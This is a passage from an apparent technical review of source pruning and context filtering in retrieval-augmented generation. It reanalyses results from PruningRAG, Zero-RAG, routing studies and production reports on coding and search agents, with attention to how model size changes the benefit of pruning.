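The benefit of pruning also depends on how well the model picks sources. When Yu and colleagues used a model they had not fine-tuned for this task, the score fell from 17.65 without source pruning to 14.52 in one comparison, and from 16.77 to 11.67 in another. (The paper prints the heading "5 web pages + API" over both, but the second presumably had fifty pages.) The score also fell in two comparisons with HyDE, a search method in which a model first writes an imaginary answer and then looks for text that resembles it. Those drops were from 19.18 to 18.89 and from 19.18 to 15.89. Fine-tuning the model that picks sources turned all four losses into gains of between 5.5 and 8.4 points.

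### Results by model size

With the fine-tuned picker, the 70B model's accuracy rose from 47.84% to 48.14%, a difference of about four questions. The paper reports a 6.27% gain, but its figures give 0.30 points, or 0.627% of the starting accuracy, so the decimal point is probably off by one place. The 3B model did not lose accuracy either.

Source pruning helped the 8B model most clearly and hurt the 1B model. Here are their results in both comparisons, first without source pruning and then with it. The missing rates can be calculated from the accuracy and hallucination rates.

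| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Missing rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, first comparison | 39.97 → 44.56 | 22.32 → 21.23 | 37.7 → 34.2 | 17.65 → 23.33 |
| 8B, second comparison | 39.53 → 43.15 | 22.76 → 18.01 | 37.7 → 38.8 | 16.77 → 25.14 |
| 1B, first comparison | 16.19 → 14.29 | 16.92 → 15.17 | 66.9 → 70.5 | −0.73 → −0.88 |
| 1B, second comparison | 15.17 → 14.08 | 19.62 → 15.10 | 65.2 → 70.8 | −4.45 → −1.02 |

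Yu and colleagues suggest that pruning may have removed some useful knowledge along with the misleading text, and that a model this small may depend more on what it is given. They add that the 1B model "can also significantly reduce hallucinations".

The missing rates change the interpretation of both results. In the first comparison, the 1B model gave 26 fewer right answers, 24 fewer wrong ones and 50 more "I don't know"s after pruning. It answered fewer questions, 404 instead of 454, but got 49% of them right both before and after. In the second comparison, pruning raised the share of its answers that were right from 44% to 48%.

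The 1B model is also barely usable on this benchmark, with or without pruning. All four of its scores are below zero, so it would have done better by declining every question.

### Could the loss be chance?

A loss of 26 or 15 right answers out of 1,371 questions is small enough that chance might explain it. The paper's percentages allow a rough check, though the calculation here is not one that Yu and colleagues made. Treat the runs with and without pruning as independent samples, with *p*₁ and *p*₂ as the two accuracies and *n* as the number of questions. The standard error of the difference is then

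√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

The standard error for the first comparison is 1.37 points, so the loss of 1.90 points is about 1.4 standard errors. A difference that large would occur by chance about one time in six.

| Change in the 1B model's answers | Number of answers | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer right, first comparison | 26 | 1.4 |
| Fewer right, second comparison | 15 | 0.8 |
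| Fewer wrong, first comparison | 24 | 1.2 |
| Fewer wrong, second comparison | 62 | 3.1 |

By this test, only the larger fall in hallucination is clearly more than noise. The two losses in accuracy come from the same model and the same questions, so they aren't independent evidence.

The runs aren't independent, however, because the model answered the same questions each time. A paired test would suit them better. It compares the number of questions the model got right only without pruning to the number it got right only with pruning, and ignores the rest. In the first comparison, those numbers differ by 26, but the totals don't show how large either is. If pruning lost 63 correct answers and gained 37, the net loss is 2.6 standard errors and probably real. If it lost 163 and gained 137, the net loss is 1.5 standard errors.

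The loss in the first comparison would reach two standard errors if fewer than about 170 questions changed, and the loss in the second if fewer than about 56 did. Checking this would require the 1B model's answer to each question. Even then, the test would cover only this one trained picker, and retraining it might give a somewhat different result.

### If the loss is real

If pruning did make the 1B model less accurate, the reason may be that the picker chose the wrong sources for it, rather than that small models know less. The 8B model got 32.38% right from the data service alone, compared with 24.80% from web pages. The 1B model got 4.23% right from the data service and 12.83% from five web pages. A picker that drops the web pages in favor of the data service would therefore help the 8B model but remove the 1B model's better source.

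The 1B model answered 16.19% of questions correctly with both sources and 4.23% with the data service alone, so it loses about 12 right answers per 100 questions without the web pages. At that rate, the picker could cause the whole loss in the first comparison by removing the web pages from only 16% of the questions. The hand-made rule in the competition entry removed them from 42%. The accuracy figures are averages, though, and the web pages may be less useful than usual on the questions that the picker sends to the data service.

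The results at other sizes fit this explanation fairly well. The 70B model gained 0.3 points, while the 8B model, which is the same size as the model that does the picking, gained 4.6 and 3.6. If pruning helped models more the less they depended on retrieved text, the 70B model should have gained the most. But a 70B model may also ignore bad text well enough to gain little from any filter.

Another possibility is that the picker sometimes drops both sources. The 8B model can answer 17.94% of the questions from parametric knowledge, and a 1B model can surely answer fewer. Of the rival explanations, this is the closest to the original suspicion, but it concerns only the decision to use no source. A designer could forbid that for small models and still prune.

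When the picker drops both sources, the result also depends on the prompt. The prompt on USTCAGI's page tells the model to use only the references, not its prior knowledge, and to answer "I don't know" if there are none. As in Fasolino's test, such an instruction keeps a model from answering from memory, so dropping both sources would raise the missing rate. That rate did rise for the 1B model, but it fell for the 8B model in the first comparison, so either the picker seldom drops both sources or its gains on other questions hid the effect. Yu and colleagues must have used a different prompt for at least some tests, because the 8B model could not have got 17.94% right without text under this one.

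The kind of text the 1B model was left with may also have made it more cautious. Yu and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning helps with noisy web pages, but with the data service it can make a model overly cautious, giving fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. Ouyang and colleagues found the same tradeoff with Llama 3 70B, which got 53.32% right and 24.80% wrong without step-by-step reasoning, and 46.75% right and 15.54% wrong with it. If the picker more often leaves the 1B model with only the data service's reply, this could explain why right and wrong answers fell by about the same number in the first comparison.

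A few further runs could separate these explanations. The simplest would be to train a second picker on labels from the 1B model's own answers. If the loss disappears, the first picker was a poor match for the model, and if it remains, the small model probably needs more text than any picker leaves it. Another run could drop sources at random, as often as the picker does. If the picker helps the 1B model, the model should do worse with random choices. A closed-book run of the 1B model would show how much worse it does without either source.

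The result is weak evidence that source pruning harms small models in general, but better evidence that the best source for one model can be the worst for another. The 1B model's difficulty was not a lack of retrieved facts, since the data service presumably returned the same replies to the 8B model, which used them to answer more than seven times as many questions correctly.

### Later work on choosing sources

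Some later systems choose among sources by how trustworthy they are. Hwang, Park and colleagues, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, point out that ordinary retrieval considers only whether a text is relevant to the question, so it can pick up false information from an unreliable source. Their system, RA-RAG, estimates each source's reliability and takes it into account. *HydraRAG*, by Tan, Wang and colleagues, combines source reliability with the meaning of the text and the links in a knowledge graph, a database of connected facts, and needs no training. Reliability is a property of the source, so a filter based on it is less likely than PruningRAG's picker to favor one answering model over another. But a small model can still misread a reliable source, as the 1B model apparently did with the data service.

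The closest comparison across model sizes is still by Ning and colleagues, who found that shrinking a single collection hurt the smallest model the most. But overall, they report that mid-sized models tend to gain the most from a larger collection, while tiny and large ones gain less. The tiny models may need the text but be too small to make much use of it, which also fairly describes PruningRAG's 1B model with the data service.

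## Trials of removing what the model already knows

If the best source for one model can be the worst for another, a designer might prune text for a particular model. *Zero-RAG* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) prunes the stored corpus this way, deleting sentences whose facts the answering model already knows.

A smaller corpus is faster to search, and Luo and colleagues also argue that text the model doesn't need can harm its answers. When they added the matching passage to the prompt for questions a 70-billion-parameter model had answered correctly on its own, accuracy fell by about 20 points. Part of this fall comes from testing only questions the model already knew, as in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*

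### The Mastery-Score

A model may be able to recite a sentence from its training data without being able to use the fact in an answer. Luo and colleagues therefore test each sentence with questions. GPT-4o mini writes questions that the sentence answers, and the answering model tries them without any text. The Mastery-Score is the share it gets right:

Mastery-Score = questions answered correctly / questions asked

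In the Zero-RAG paper's example, the sentence "Queen Victoria became Empress of India in 1876" yielded four questions: who became Empress of India in 1876, in what year Victoria became Empress, what title she acquired in 1876, and which British monarch became Empress of India in 1876. Llama 3 70B answered all four correctly, so the score was 4/4 = 1.0, and Zero-RAG deleted the sentence. If the model had got the year wrong, the score would have been 0.75.

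The first and last questions are nearly the same, so one fact counts twice in the score. The questions also repeat most of the sentence, which makes the missing piece easier to recall. A model that passes this test might still need the sentence for a multi-step question that never mentions Victoria.

The corpus was a copy of Wikipedia with 138,390,600 sentences. Scoring every sentence with four questions would take more than 550 million answers, so Luo and colleagues scored a sample and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict the score from the sentence alone. They don't report how close its predictions came to the measured scores.

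Zero-RAG then ranked all the sentences by predicted score and deleted a fixed share, from 10% to 70%. If the share is set at 30%, it deletes 30% of the corpus even when the model knows only 10% of it.

Luo and colleagues contradict themselves about whether to delete high-scoring or low-scoring sentences. They write that they prune sentences with high scores, and the Victoria example is consistent with this. But one of their formulas defines redundant text as text that overlaps little with the model's knowledge, their stated rule is to prune sentences whose predicted score is below the threshold, and they describe a score of 0 as "complete redundancy". These are probably errors in the write-up, but if the software followed them, it deleted the text that overlapped least with the model's knowledge.

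### The router and the fine-tuning

Without the Victoria sentence, the system would respond to a question about her title by retrieving other sentences about India or the monarchy, which could mislead the model. Luo and colleagues add two parts to prevent this.

The first is a query router, a classifier that decides whether a question needs a search. Its training data comes from running the answering model without retrieval on questions from each dataset and labeling a question "mastered" if the answer is right. Questions the router classifies as mastered skip retrieval. Under Adaptive Retrieval, the popularity-based method from *When Not to Trust Language Models*, GPT-3 used BM25 for only 40% of the PopQA questions.

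The second part, noise-tolerant tuning, fine-tunes the answering model to give the right answer whether a question comes with relevant text, distracting text or no text. It resembles the training on mixed passages by Yoran and colleagues.

The tuning changed the scores much more than the pruning did. Before tuning, retrieval lowered Llama 3.3 70B's average over four datasets from 49.0% to 47.4%. After tuning, the model averaged 54.5% without retrieval and 58.7% with it. Retrieval raised Llama 3 8B's average from 35.7% to 41.1% even before tuning. Deleting all the retrieved text would therefore have slightly helped the untuned 70B model and clearly hurt the untuned 8B model.

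### Losses by model size

Luo and colleagues tested the system on PopQA, HotpotQA, TriviaQA and EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from a database of facts. The averages below are not in the paper. Each is the mean of a model's four scores, and the drops in score are differences between the unrounded averages.

| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model, no retrieval | 38.5 | 50.9 | 54.5 |
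| Tuned model, retrieval for every question | 49.9 | 59.0 | 58.7 |
| Router added, full corpus | 44.3 | 54.8 | 58.4 |
| Router, 30% of the corpus deleted | 40.5 | 53.2 | 56.5 |
| Cost of the router, in points | 5.6 | 4.2 | 0.3 |
| Cost of the deletion, in points | 3.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

The deletion lowered Llama 3 8B's scores by an average of 3.84 points and Llama 3.3 70B's by an average of 1.82 points. The smaller model lost more on all four datasets: PopQA (2.38 points versus 0.98), HotpotQA (3.32 versus 2.76), TriviaQA (4.15 versus 0.27) and EntityQuestions (5.52 versus 3.27).

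Luo and colleagues interpret the 8B result differently. Because accuracy fell by only about four points when 30% of the corpus was deleted, they conclude that small models also hold much redundant knowledge. They may be right, but four points is a large loss for this model. Retrieval with the router had raised its score by 5.8 points over the tuned model alone, and the deletion removed two-thirds of that gain, compared with 41% and 47% for the two 70B models.

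With the router and the deletion together, the tuned 8B model scored 40.5%, slightly below the 41.1% that the untuned model scored with ordinary retrieval from the full corpus. According to the caption of the 8B table, however, pruning improves "overall performance". With the same procedure, Llama 3.3 70B rose from its untuned score of 47.4% to 56.5%, but only because of the tuning.

With the router, Llama 3 8B lost 5.6 points and Llama 3 70B, from the same generation, lost 4.2. Llama 3.3 70B lost only 0.3 points, but it is from a later generation, so the difference between it and the 8B model can't be attributed to size alone.

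A perfect router would not lower scores, since it would skip retrieval only when the model could answer alone. For both Llama 3 models, using the router lost about half of the gain from retrieval (5.6 of 11.4 points at 8B and 4.2 of 8.2 at 70B). The router seems to have been about equally poor at both sizes, and its mistakes lowered the small model's score more because retrieval helped that model more. Sending a random half of the questions to retrieval would have given about the same scores. Luo and colleagues don't report how many questions skipped retrieval, so it isn't clear whether these routers did any better than random selection.

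With Llama 3.3 70B, the router did beat both always retrieving and never retrieving on two datasets, HotpotQA and TriviaQA. On HotpotQA, it scored 51.3%, compared with 49.1% when the model always used retrieval and 47.5% when it never did.

### Whose knowledge was deleted?

The 8B model may have lost more because the system deleted the wrong sentences for it. Luo and colleagues describe only one predictor, which they trained on the scores of a 70B model. If they used the same pruned corpus for both models, it lacked sentences that the 70B model knew but the 8B model did not. The test would then not show how much the 8B model would lose from a corpus pruned to its own knowledge.

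A test with Qwen 2 72B fits this explanation. Across the three datasets tested, Qwen lost an average of 2.8 points after the 30% deletion, compared with 3.3 for Llama 3 8B and 1.2 and 1.3 for the two Llama 70B models. If the deleted sentences contained facts that a Llama model knew, a Qwen model of the same size could well not know some of them. However, the Qwen table has at least one mistake, because its scores for the tuned model without retrieval are exactly those of Llama 3.3 70B.

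It is also uncertain how well the Mastery-Score identifies facts the model already knows. When Zero-RAG deleted 70% of the corpus, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 54.4%, about the same as the tuned model with no retrieval. The remaining 30% should have been the text the model knew least, and so the most useful to retrieve, but it added little or nothing on average. Perhaps the lowest-scoring sentences are so obscure that hardly any questions are about them.

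Luo and colleagues did not compare their method with random deletion, but results from Ning and colleagues allow a rough comparison. When Ning and colleagues removed a third of their web collection roughly at random, by cutting it from twelve parts to eight, exact match fell by at most 2.0 points for any of five models on any of three datasets. The losses showed no clear trend with model size. Llama 3.3 70B's loss of 1.8 points in Luo and colleagues' test is no better than these. But web pages repeat the same facts more often than Wikipedia does, so random deletion would probably lower accuracy more in Luo and colleagues' Wikipedia corpus.

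A small drop in accuracy also doesn't prove that the model knew the deleted text. In *Pruning the Index Contents for Memory Efficient Open-Domain QA*, Fajcik, Docekal and colleagues (2021) deleted 92% of Wikipedia's passages without considering what any model knew. They trained a classifier to distinguish passages that had answered someone's question from random passages, then kept the 1.7 million most similar to those that had answered one. Exact match fell from 55.0% to 52.6% on Natural Questions and from 69.9% to 68.0% on TriviaQA. The whole system had only 1.3 billion parameters, so a small system can do without most of a corpus if people rarely ask about the deleted text.

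Singh and colleagues let models retrieve text from their own training data and found that even text a model has seen in training can be worth keeping.

### Skipping retrieval at 8 and 32 billion parameters

A cleaner comparison of sizes comes from Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*. They gave Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B the same questions and up to five passages from the same index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. With five passages, the results in percent were:

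| | TriviaQA, 8B | TriviaQA, 32B | Natural Questions, 8B | Natural Questions, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without passages | 54.1 | 68.2 | 23.7 | 34.8 |
| Accuracy with passages | 55.5 | 61.6 | 32.3 | 34.6 |
| Wrong answers turned right (*g*) | 14.7 | 9.2 | 16.9 | 12.3 |
| Right answers turned wrong (*h*) | 13.2 | 15.8 | 8.4 | 12.5 |

Deleting all the passages would lower the 8B model's score by 1.4 points on TriviaQA and 8.6 on Natural Questions. It would raise the 32B model's score by 6.6 points on TriviaQA and leave it about the same on Natural Questions.

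The two models used the passages about equally well. On TriviaQA, the passages corrected 32% of the 8B model's wrong answers and 29% of the 32B model's, but made 24% and 23% of their right answers wrong. On Natural Questions, they corrected 22% and 19% of the wrong answers and made 35% and 36% of the right ones wrong. Nearly all of the difference between the models' results comes from how much each knew beforehand. The 8B model therefore resembles the hypothetical small model that reads as well as the large one, and this is the best evidence so far that removal can hurt a smaller model because it knows less. The evidence doesn't extend to models of one or two billion parameters, which may read much less well.

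The result also depends on a fairly weak search. When Dong and colleagues gave the 8B model passages from small pools that usually contained the answer, its accuracy on TriviaQA rose to 84.1%. They didn't run the 32B model on those pools.

Dong and colleagues then tested a simple router that skips or reduces retrieval when the model is confident in its closed-book answer. They compared it with the best policy that ignores the question, such as always reading one passage or reading five for a random share of questions. With an average of at most three passages per question from the Wikipedia index, the router beat that policy on TriviaQA by 4.8 points with the 8B model and 1.0 with the 32B model. The 32B model had little to gain on TriviaQA because never retrieving was already a good policy for it. On Natural Questions, the router gained 0.6 points with the 8B model (not statistically significant)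 and 3.9 with the 32B model.

This router must first answer each question without retrieved text, which takes nearly as long as answering with one passage. It therefore saves time only if it skips retrieval for most questions. Luo and colleagues' classifier avoids that delay, but it must be trained on questions with known answers.

Very small models are probably poor at judging what they know, but this is unlikely to explain what happened to Llama 3 8B. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) found that small models rank their own answers by confidence about as reliably as large ones. In *One Axis, No Brake* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model did little better than chance, but models from 7 to 72 billion parameters did not improve steadily with size.

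Other studies comparing models of different sizes disagree about which ones benefit from retrieval. *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (2024) found that it helped small models most and sometimes harmed large ones. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) found almost the reverse on biomedical questions. Retrieval often lowered the accuracy of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and left 70B models within a point or two of their closed-book scores.

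A model's size may also matter less than how recent it is. In *Rethinking the Necessity of Adaptive Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a filter that can drop some or all of the passages for a question. They concluded that it improves answers for weaker models but mainly saves computation for stronger ones. Alpaca 7B, a model from 2023, had an average score of 18.0 when it read all ten passages and 20.2 with the filter. The newer Qwen3 8B, which is almost the same size, scored 34.2 with all ten passages and 32.8 with the filter when using reasoning.

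### When the answering model changes

A company may keep its document collection for many years and replace its answering model every few months. If the company removes text that the old model already knew, the collection is safe to use with the new model only if that model knows everything the old one did.

New models often get questions wrong that their predecessors answered correctly. Sheng and Lu (2026) studied such errors in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. In one example, Qwen 2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. A corpus pruned for Qwen 2.5 might therefore lack the sentence about the blue whale that Qwen3 needs. *MUSCLE* (2024) found the same kind of loss between Llama 1 and Llama 2, and more of it when the newer model was only slightly better overall. Some of these new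 errors could be lapses in reasoning or in following the answer format, which a retrieved sentence wouldn't fix.

Facts may also change after the model has learned them, such as the name of a company's chief executive. If the predictor gives the updated sentence a high score because it resembles one the model has learned, Zero-RAG deletes that sentence and the router sends the question to a model with the old answer.

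A designer can guard against both problems by keeping the deleted sentences and rescoring the corpus after each change of model. Rescoring Wikipedia requires new test questions, a newly trained predictor and another 138 million predictions, so the savings from deletion have to justify this work. In Luo and colleagues' tests, deleting 30% of the corpus reduced average search time from 12.3 to 9.7 seconds.

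A corpus that serves several models needs a more cautious pruning rule. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 38 models recalled scholarly references. Recall improved with model size and with how often a topic appeared in the training data. Within a single model family, these two factors explained 74% to 94% of the variation in recall. A small model should therefore recall mostly the common facts that larger models in its family also recall, and lack many of the rarer ones. When a large and a small model from one family share a corpus, it is safer to prune by the small model's scores, although this leaves less to delete. Across four families, the same two factors explained only 60% of the variation. For a mixed group of models, the designer would therefore have to score each model and delete only the sentences whose content all of them can recall.

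## Reports from systems in use

Companies that prune retrieved text for their customers often do it to save money, because they pay for every token the answering model reads. Their reports tend to give more detail about cost than about answer quality.

### Kapa's documentation assistants

Baltensperger's *How we taught a small LLM to throw away 68%* describes a pruning step added by Kapa, which builds assistants that answer questions about software products from manuals, forums and support threads. Search narrows hundreds of thousands of passages to a few hundred, a reranker orders them, and about 15 reach the answering model. Those passages account for about two-thirds of the cost of a query.

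The simplest filter would be a cut-off on the reranker's scores, but a score of 0.7 doesn't mean the same thing for every question. The reranker also scores each passage alone. In one production case, a passage supplied half the answer to a question about audit logs without mentioning them, so the reranker scored it as irrelevant. The team then tried adding invented passages of known relevance to the ranking and dropping everything below one of them. This made the cut-off comparable across questions, but the reranker still put partly relevant passages below irrelevant ones, so a cut-off low enough to keep them removed almost nothing.

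Kapa's released version gives a small language model the question and all the passages at once. The model grades each passage from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (the question can't be answered without it), with 4 for passages that help only in combination with others. The system drops passages below a set grade, but always keeps the reranker's top few in case the model grades them wrongly.

Kapa measured recall on real questions for which it knew the needed passages, counting a question as a success only if every needed passage survived. At 98% recall, passing on fewer reranked passages removed about 7% of the passages, while grading them removed nearly half. Kapa chose a more aggressive setting, which drops 68% of passages at 96% recall. This adds 0.7 seconds per query and lowers the bill by 34%, even after the cost of the pruning model is included.

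For the other 4% of questions, the answering model lost at least one passage it needed. Baltensperger doesn't report what happened to those answers. Parametric knowledge probably helps less here than on questions about Wikipedia, because even a large model is unlikely to know the details of a customer's product. There is also no measure of answer accuracy before and after pruning, so it's unclear whether removing distractors made up for the lost passages.

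The 4% is also uncertain because Baltensperger doesn't give the number of labeled questions. With 100 questions, four failures would be compatible with a true rate from 2% to 10%. Kapa also tried many settings, and if it chose among them using the same questions, the chosen setting's recall is probably slightly too high.

Kapa sells this retrieval service, so it has an interest in reporting a good result. But its account includes a baseline, failed attempts and an error rate, which an advertisement could have left out. Its ranking of the methods is probably more reliable than the exact 96% figure.

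### Anthropic's search tools

An agent that runs many searches collects far more text than a system that searches once. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a feature, released with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, that deletes old search results and other tool output as the prompt nears its length limit. Anthropic reports a 29% improvement on an internal test of agentic search, without giving the starting score. In a web search test with 100 turns, the feature cut token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks that would otherwise have exceeded the length limit. Some of the benefit may therefore come from staying within the limit rather than from removing distractors.

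Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) gives more useful figures. With the basic tools, Claude loads whole web pages into the prompt. With filtering, it writes and runs a short program that selects from the results first. Anthropic compared the two on BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are deliberately hard to find, and DeepsearchQA, whose questions have many correct answers:

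| Answering model | BrowseComp, accuracy | DeepsearchQA, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% → 46.6% | 52.6% → 59.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% → 61.6% | 69.8% → 77.3% |

The average gain was 11 points, with 24% fewer input tokens. Relevance filters achieved much smaller gains in the trials on Wikipedia passages, but whole web pages contain much more useless text than five short passages do. A customer quoted by Anthropic says Claude also uses the program to compare results with each other, which might improve the answers even if no text were removed.

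Filtering lowered price-weighted token use for Sonnet but raised it for Opus. Anthropic notes that the cost depends on how much code the model writes, but doesn't report how often that code discarded a page containing the answer. Filtering is on by default in newer versions of the tool, according to Anthropic's current documentation, *Web search tool*, and developers can turn it off to run their own comparison.

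### Pruning in coding agents

Coding agents read many files to find a few relevant lines. In *SWE-Pruner*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that reading took up 76% of the tokens when Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. In their system, the agent states what it is looking for, such as how a program handles logins, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters removes unrelated lines before the agent sees the file.

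With this filter, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 360 problems instead of 353 and used 23% fewer tokens. GLM 4.6 solved 283 instead of 277 with 38% fewer tokens. The extra solutions could easily be due to chance, but the token savings are large. On a sample of 50 problems, the success rate fell from 62% to between 50% and 54% with three cruder filters and rose to 64% with SWE-Pruner.

In a later version, *SWE-Pruner Pro*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) use the agent's own internal state to decide which lines to keep. The agent reads each output in full once, and the shortened version replaces it in later turns. The researchers tested several pruners with two mixture-of-experts models, MiMo-V2-Flash (309 billion parameters, 15 billion used per token) and Qwen3-Coder-Next (80 billion parameters, 3 billion used per token).

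| Pruner | MiMo (309B): solved | Input tokens | Qwen (80B): solved | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 326 | | 341 | |
| LongCodeZip | 344 | +6.6% | 288 | −11.1% |
| Reranked excerpts | 338 | +14.1% | 330 | −9.5% |
| SWE-Pruner | 347 | +14.9% | 320 | −8.0% |
| SWE-Pruner Pro | 345 | +7.4% | 335 | −13.5% |

Every pruner helped the larger model and hurt the smaller one, which fits the original suspicion. But the largest gain, 21 problems, is only about 1.4 standard errors, and all four gains are measured against the same unpruned run. LongCodeZip's loss of 53 problems with Qwen, the smaller model, is about 3.5 standard errors, so it is probably real. Size may not explain the difference between the models, because they come from different companies and the smaller one solved more problems than the larger one without pruning.

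Pruning also changed how long the agents worked. MiMo made more calls with every pruner, so its token use could rise even though each output was shorter. The extra calls may also have helped it solve more problems. But in one extreme case, on a test of combining information from long texts, LLMLingua2 nearly tripled MiMo's token use and lowered its accuracy from 92.4% to 87.1%.

Results also depend on the model that does the pruning. *FocusAgent* (2025) removed 61% of the text of web pages for an agent running on GPT-4.1. It also reports that Qwen models with 8 or 9 billion parameters selected text less well than larger ones. Fine-tuning can make up for a model's small size. In *Squeez*, Kovács (2026) fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model to prune tool output, and it kept 86% of the needed text while removing 92% of the tokens. A 35-billion-parameter model without this fine-tuning kept 11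 percentage points less of the needed text.

### Searching again after a wrong removal

In a system that searches only once, the answering model can't get back a passage that the filter wrongly removed. An agent can repeat the search or reopen the file, which is why Kapa first turned on pruning for customers who build agents.

*The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) found that when software agents lost old tool outputs, they fetched the deleted content again more often, but not the content they had kept. An agent that completes its task after pruning may therefore have needed the deleted text and used extra calls to get it back. Without any deletion, the median gap between reading something and fetching it again was twelve turns for one agent and six for another. A rule that deletes outputs after two turns would therefore remove the earlier copy before most of these repeat fetches.

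This might explain why GLM 4.6 took 29% to 41% more turns when it answered questions about software projects with SWE-Pruner, although it still used fewer tokens overall. Wang, Shi and colleagues attribute the extra turns to the model working more cautiously, but it may have used some of them to recover deleted lines.

Recovery also requires the agent to detect that something is missing. If the filter deletes the right opening price for Funko and leaves a wrong one, the agent has no obvious reason to look again. *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes a system that stores each removed result and leaves a short note in its place, so the agent can recover the original without running the tool again. A share price recovered this way is the price at the time of the first lookup, which may not be the one the task requires.

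*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) tested how much a stored copy of the original text helps. An agent read a long document containing twelve facts and repeatedly shortened its working memory. It recalled about 95% of the facts when it could retrieve that copy, and 33% to 56% when it could not. However, the version without retrieval replaced the text with summaries, so part of the gap may come from summarizing rather than deletion.

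Other designs make deleted passages harder to recover. Chroma (2026), which sells search infrastructure, trained a 20-billion-parameter search agent that deletes passages from its own prompt and returns a list of documents to a separate answering model. To avoid repeats, its search tool excludes every passage the agent has already seen. If the agent deletes a passage it needs, this tool won't return it again, so the agent would have to find it with a text-pattern search or by opening the document.

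Chroma reports that its agent found 73.9% of the needed documents and included 64.1% in its final list, so it lost about 13% of those it had found. Before training, the same model found 64.0% and included 36.1%, a loss of about 44%. Some of these losses may come from the final selection rather than from pruning. Early in training, Chroma weighted recall sixteen times as heavily as precision because it considered a missing document worse than a useless one.

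Larger models mostly did better without pruning. When Chroma raised the prompt limit from 24,000 to 200,000 tokens and removed the pruning tool, the agent returned a document containing the answer for 80% of financial questions with GPT-5.2, up from 65%, and for 90% with Claude Opus 4.5, up from 82%. Chroma's explanation is that a tight limit makes agents stop searching early. The test changed the limit and the pruning together, so it can't separate their effects.

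### What the reports leave out

To judge whether pruning helps small and large models differently, a report would need an unpruned comparison, a count of needed passages lost, and results for several model sizes. None of these has all three:

| Report | Unpruned comparison | Needed text lost | Results by model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltensperger | For cost, not for answers | 4% of questions | No |
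| Anthropic, web search | Yes | Not reported | Two models of unpublished size |
| *SWE-Pruner Pro* | Yes | Not reported | 80B and 309B, from different families |
| Chroma | Yes, but with a higher length limit | About 13% of documents found | No pruned and unpruned results for small models |

The missing count of wrong removals matters most for agents. An agent can search again after a wrong removal, so its final accuracy may not reflect mistakes that would harm answers much more in a system that searches only once.

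### Small models on phones and laptops

The companies' reports contain little about very small answering models, which are the ones most likely to run on a phone. *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Killingback, Zamani and colleagues, April 2026) reports tests of models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters. Its method compresses passages into vectors, but the researchers also fine-tuned the same models to read ordinary text. The table shows exact match in percent, with at most 256 tokens of text. ColBERT is a strong retriever that compares the question and passage token by token.

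| | SmolLM2 135M: Natural Questions | TriviaQA | Gemma 3 1B: Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieved text | 6.9 | 11.0 | 14.2 | 26.7 |
| Text found by BM25 | 16.3 | 40.9 | 19.5 | 46.8 |
| Text found by ColBERT | 32.8 | 52.0 | 36.1 | 54.5 |

Deleting all of ColBERT's text would cost the smaller model 25.9 and 41.0 points, and the larger one 21.9 and 27.8. Even a model with 135 million parameters can evidently make good use of retrieved text once it has been fine-tuned for the task, unlike the untuned 360-million-parameter model in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*

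But these models needed little text. On Natural Questions, accuracy peaked at one or two passages with the researchers' own retriever, the strongest of those tested, and at about three with ColBERT. With BM25, it was still rising at five. When the 135-million-parameter model read compressed passages, exact match fell from 34.3% with one passage to 29.3% with five.

Killingback and colleagues suggest that additional passages mostly add noise when a strong retriever puts the right passage first, but that each one is another chance to find the answer when a weak retriever puts a wrong passage first. In the break-even rule, *g* for the second passage is small after a good search and large after a bad one. Training may also contribute to the decline, because the compressed-passage models were trained on only one to three passages at a time and may have handled five less well.

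On a phone, a short prompt also saves memory, because the model stores intermediate results for every token it reads and shares the memory with everything else on the device. If the retriever is strong, keeping only the top one or two passages saves that memory without a separate filtering model. The same cut with BM25 would remove answers the small model needs, so improving the search should come first. A laptop usually has more memory and might have room for more passages or for a filter such as Provence.

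Cutting retrieved passages too short can be worse than deleting them. When Gemma got only the first 16 tokens of the text ColBERT retrieved, it scored 10.4% on Natural Questions, below the 14.2% it scored with no retrieved text.

All of these tests used Wikipedia, because the researchers found no realistic collection of personal documents. No model has learned the answers to questions about someone's messages or medical records, so a large model would have no advantage over a small one when a filter deletes the answer.
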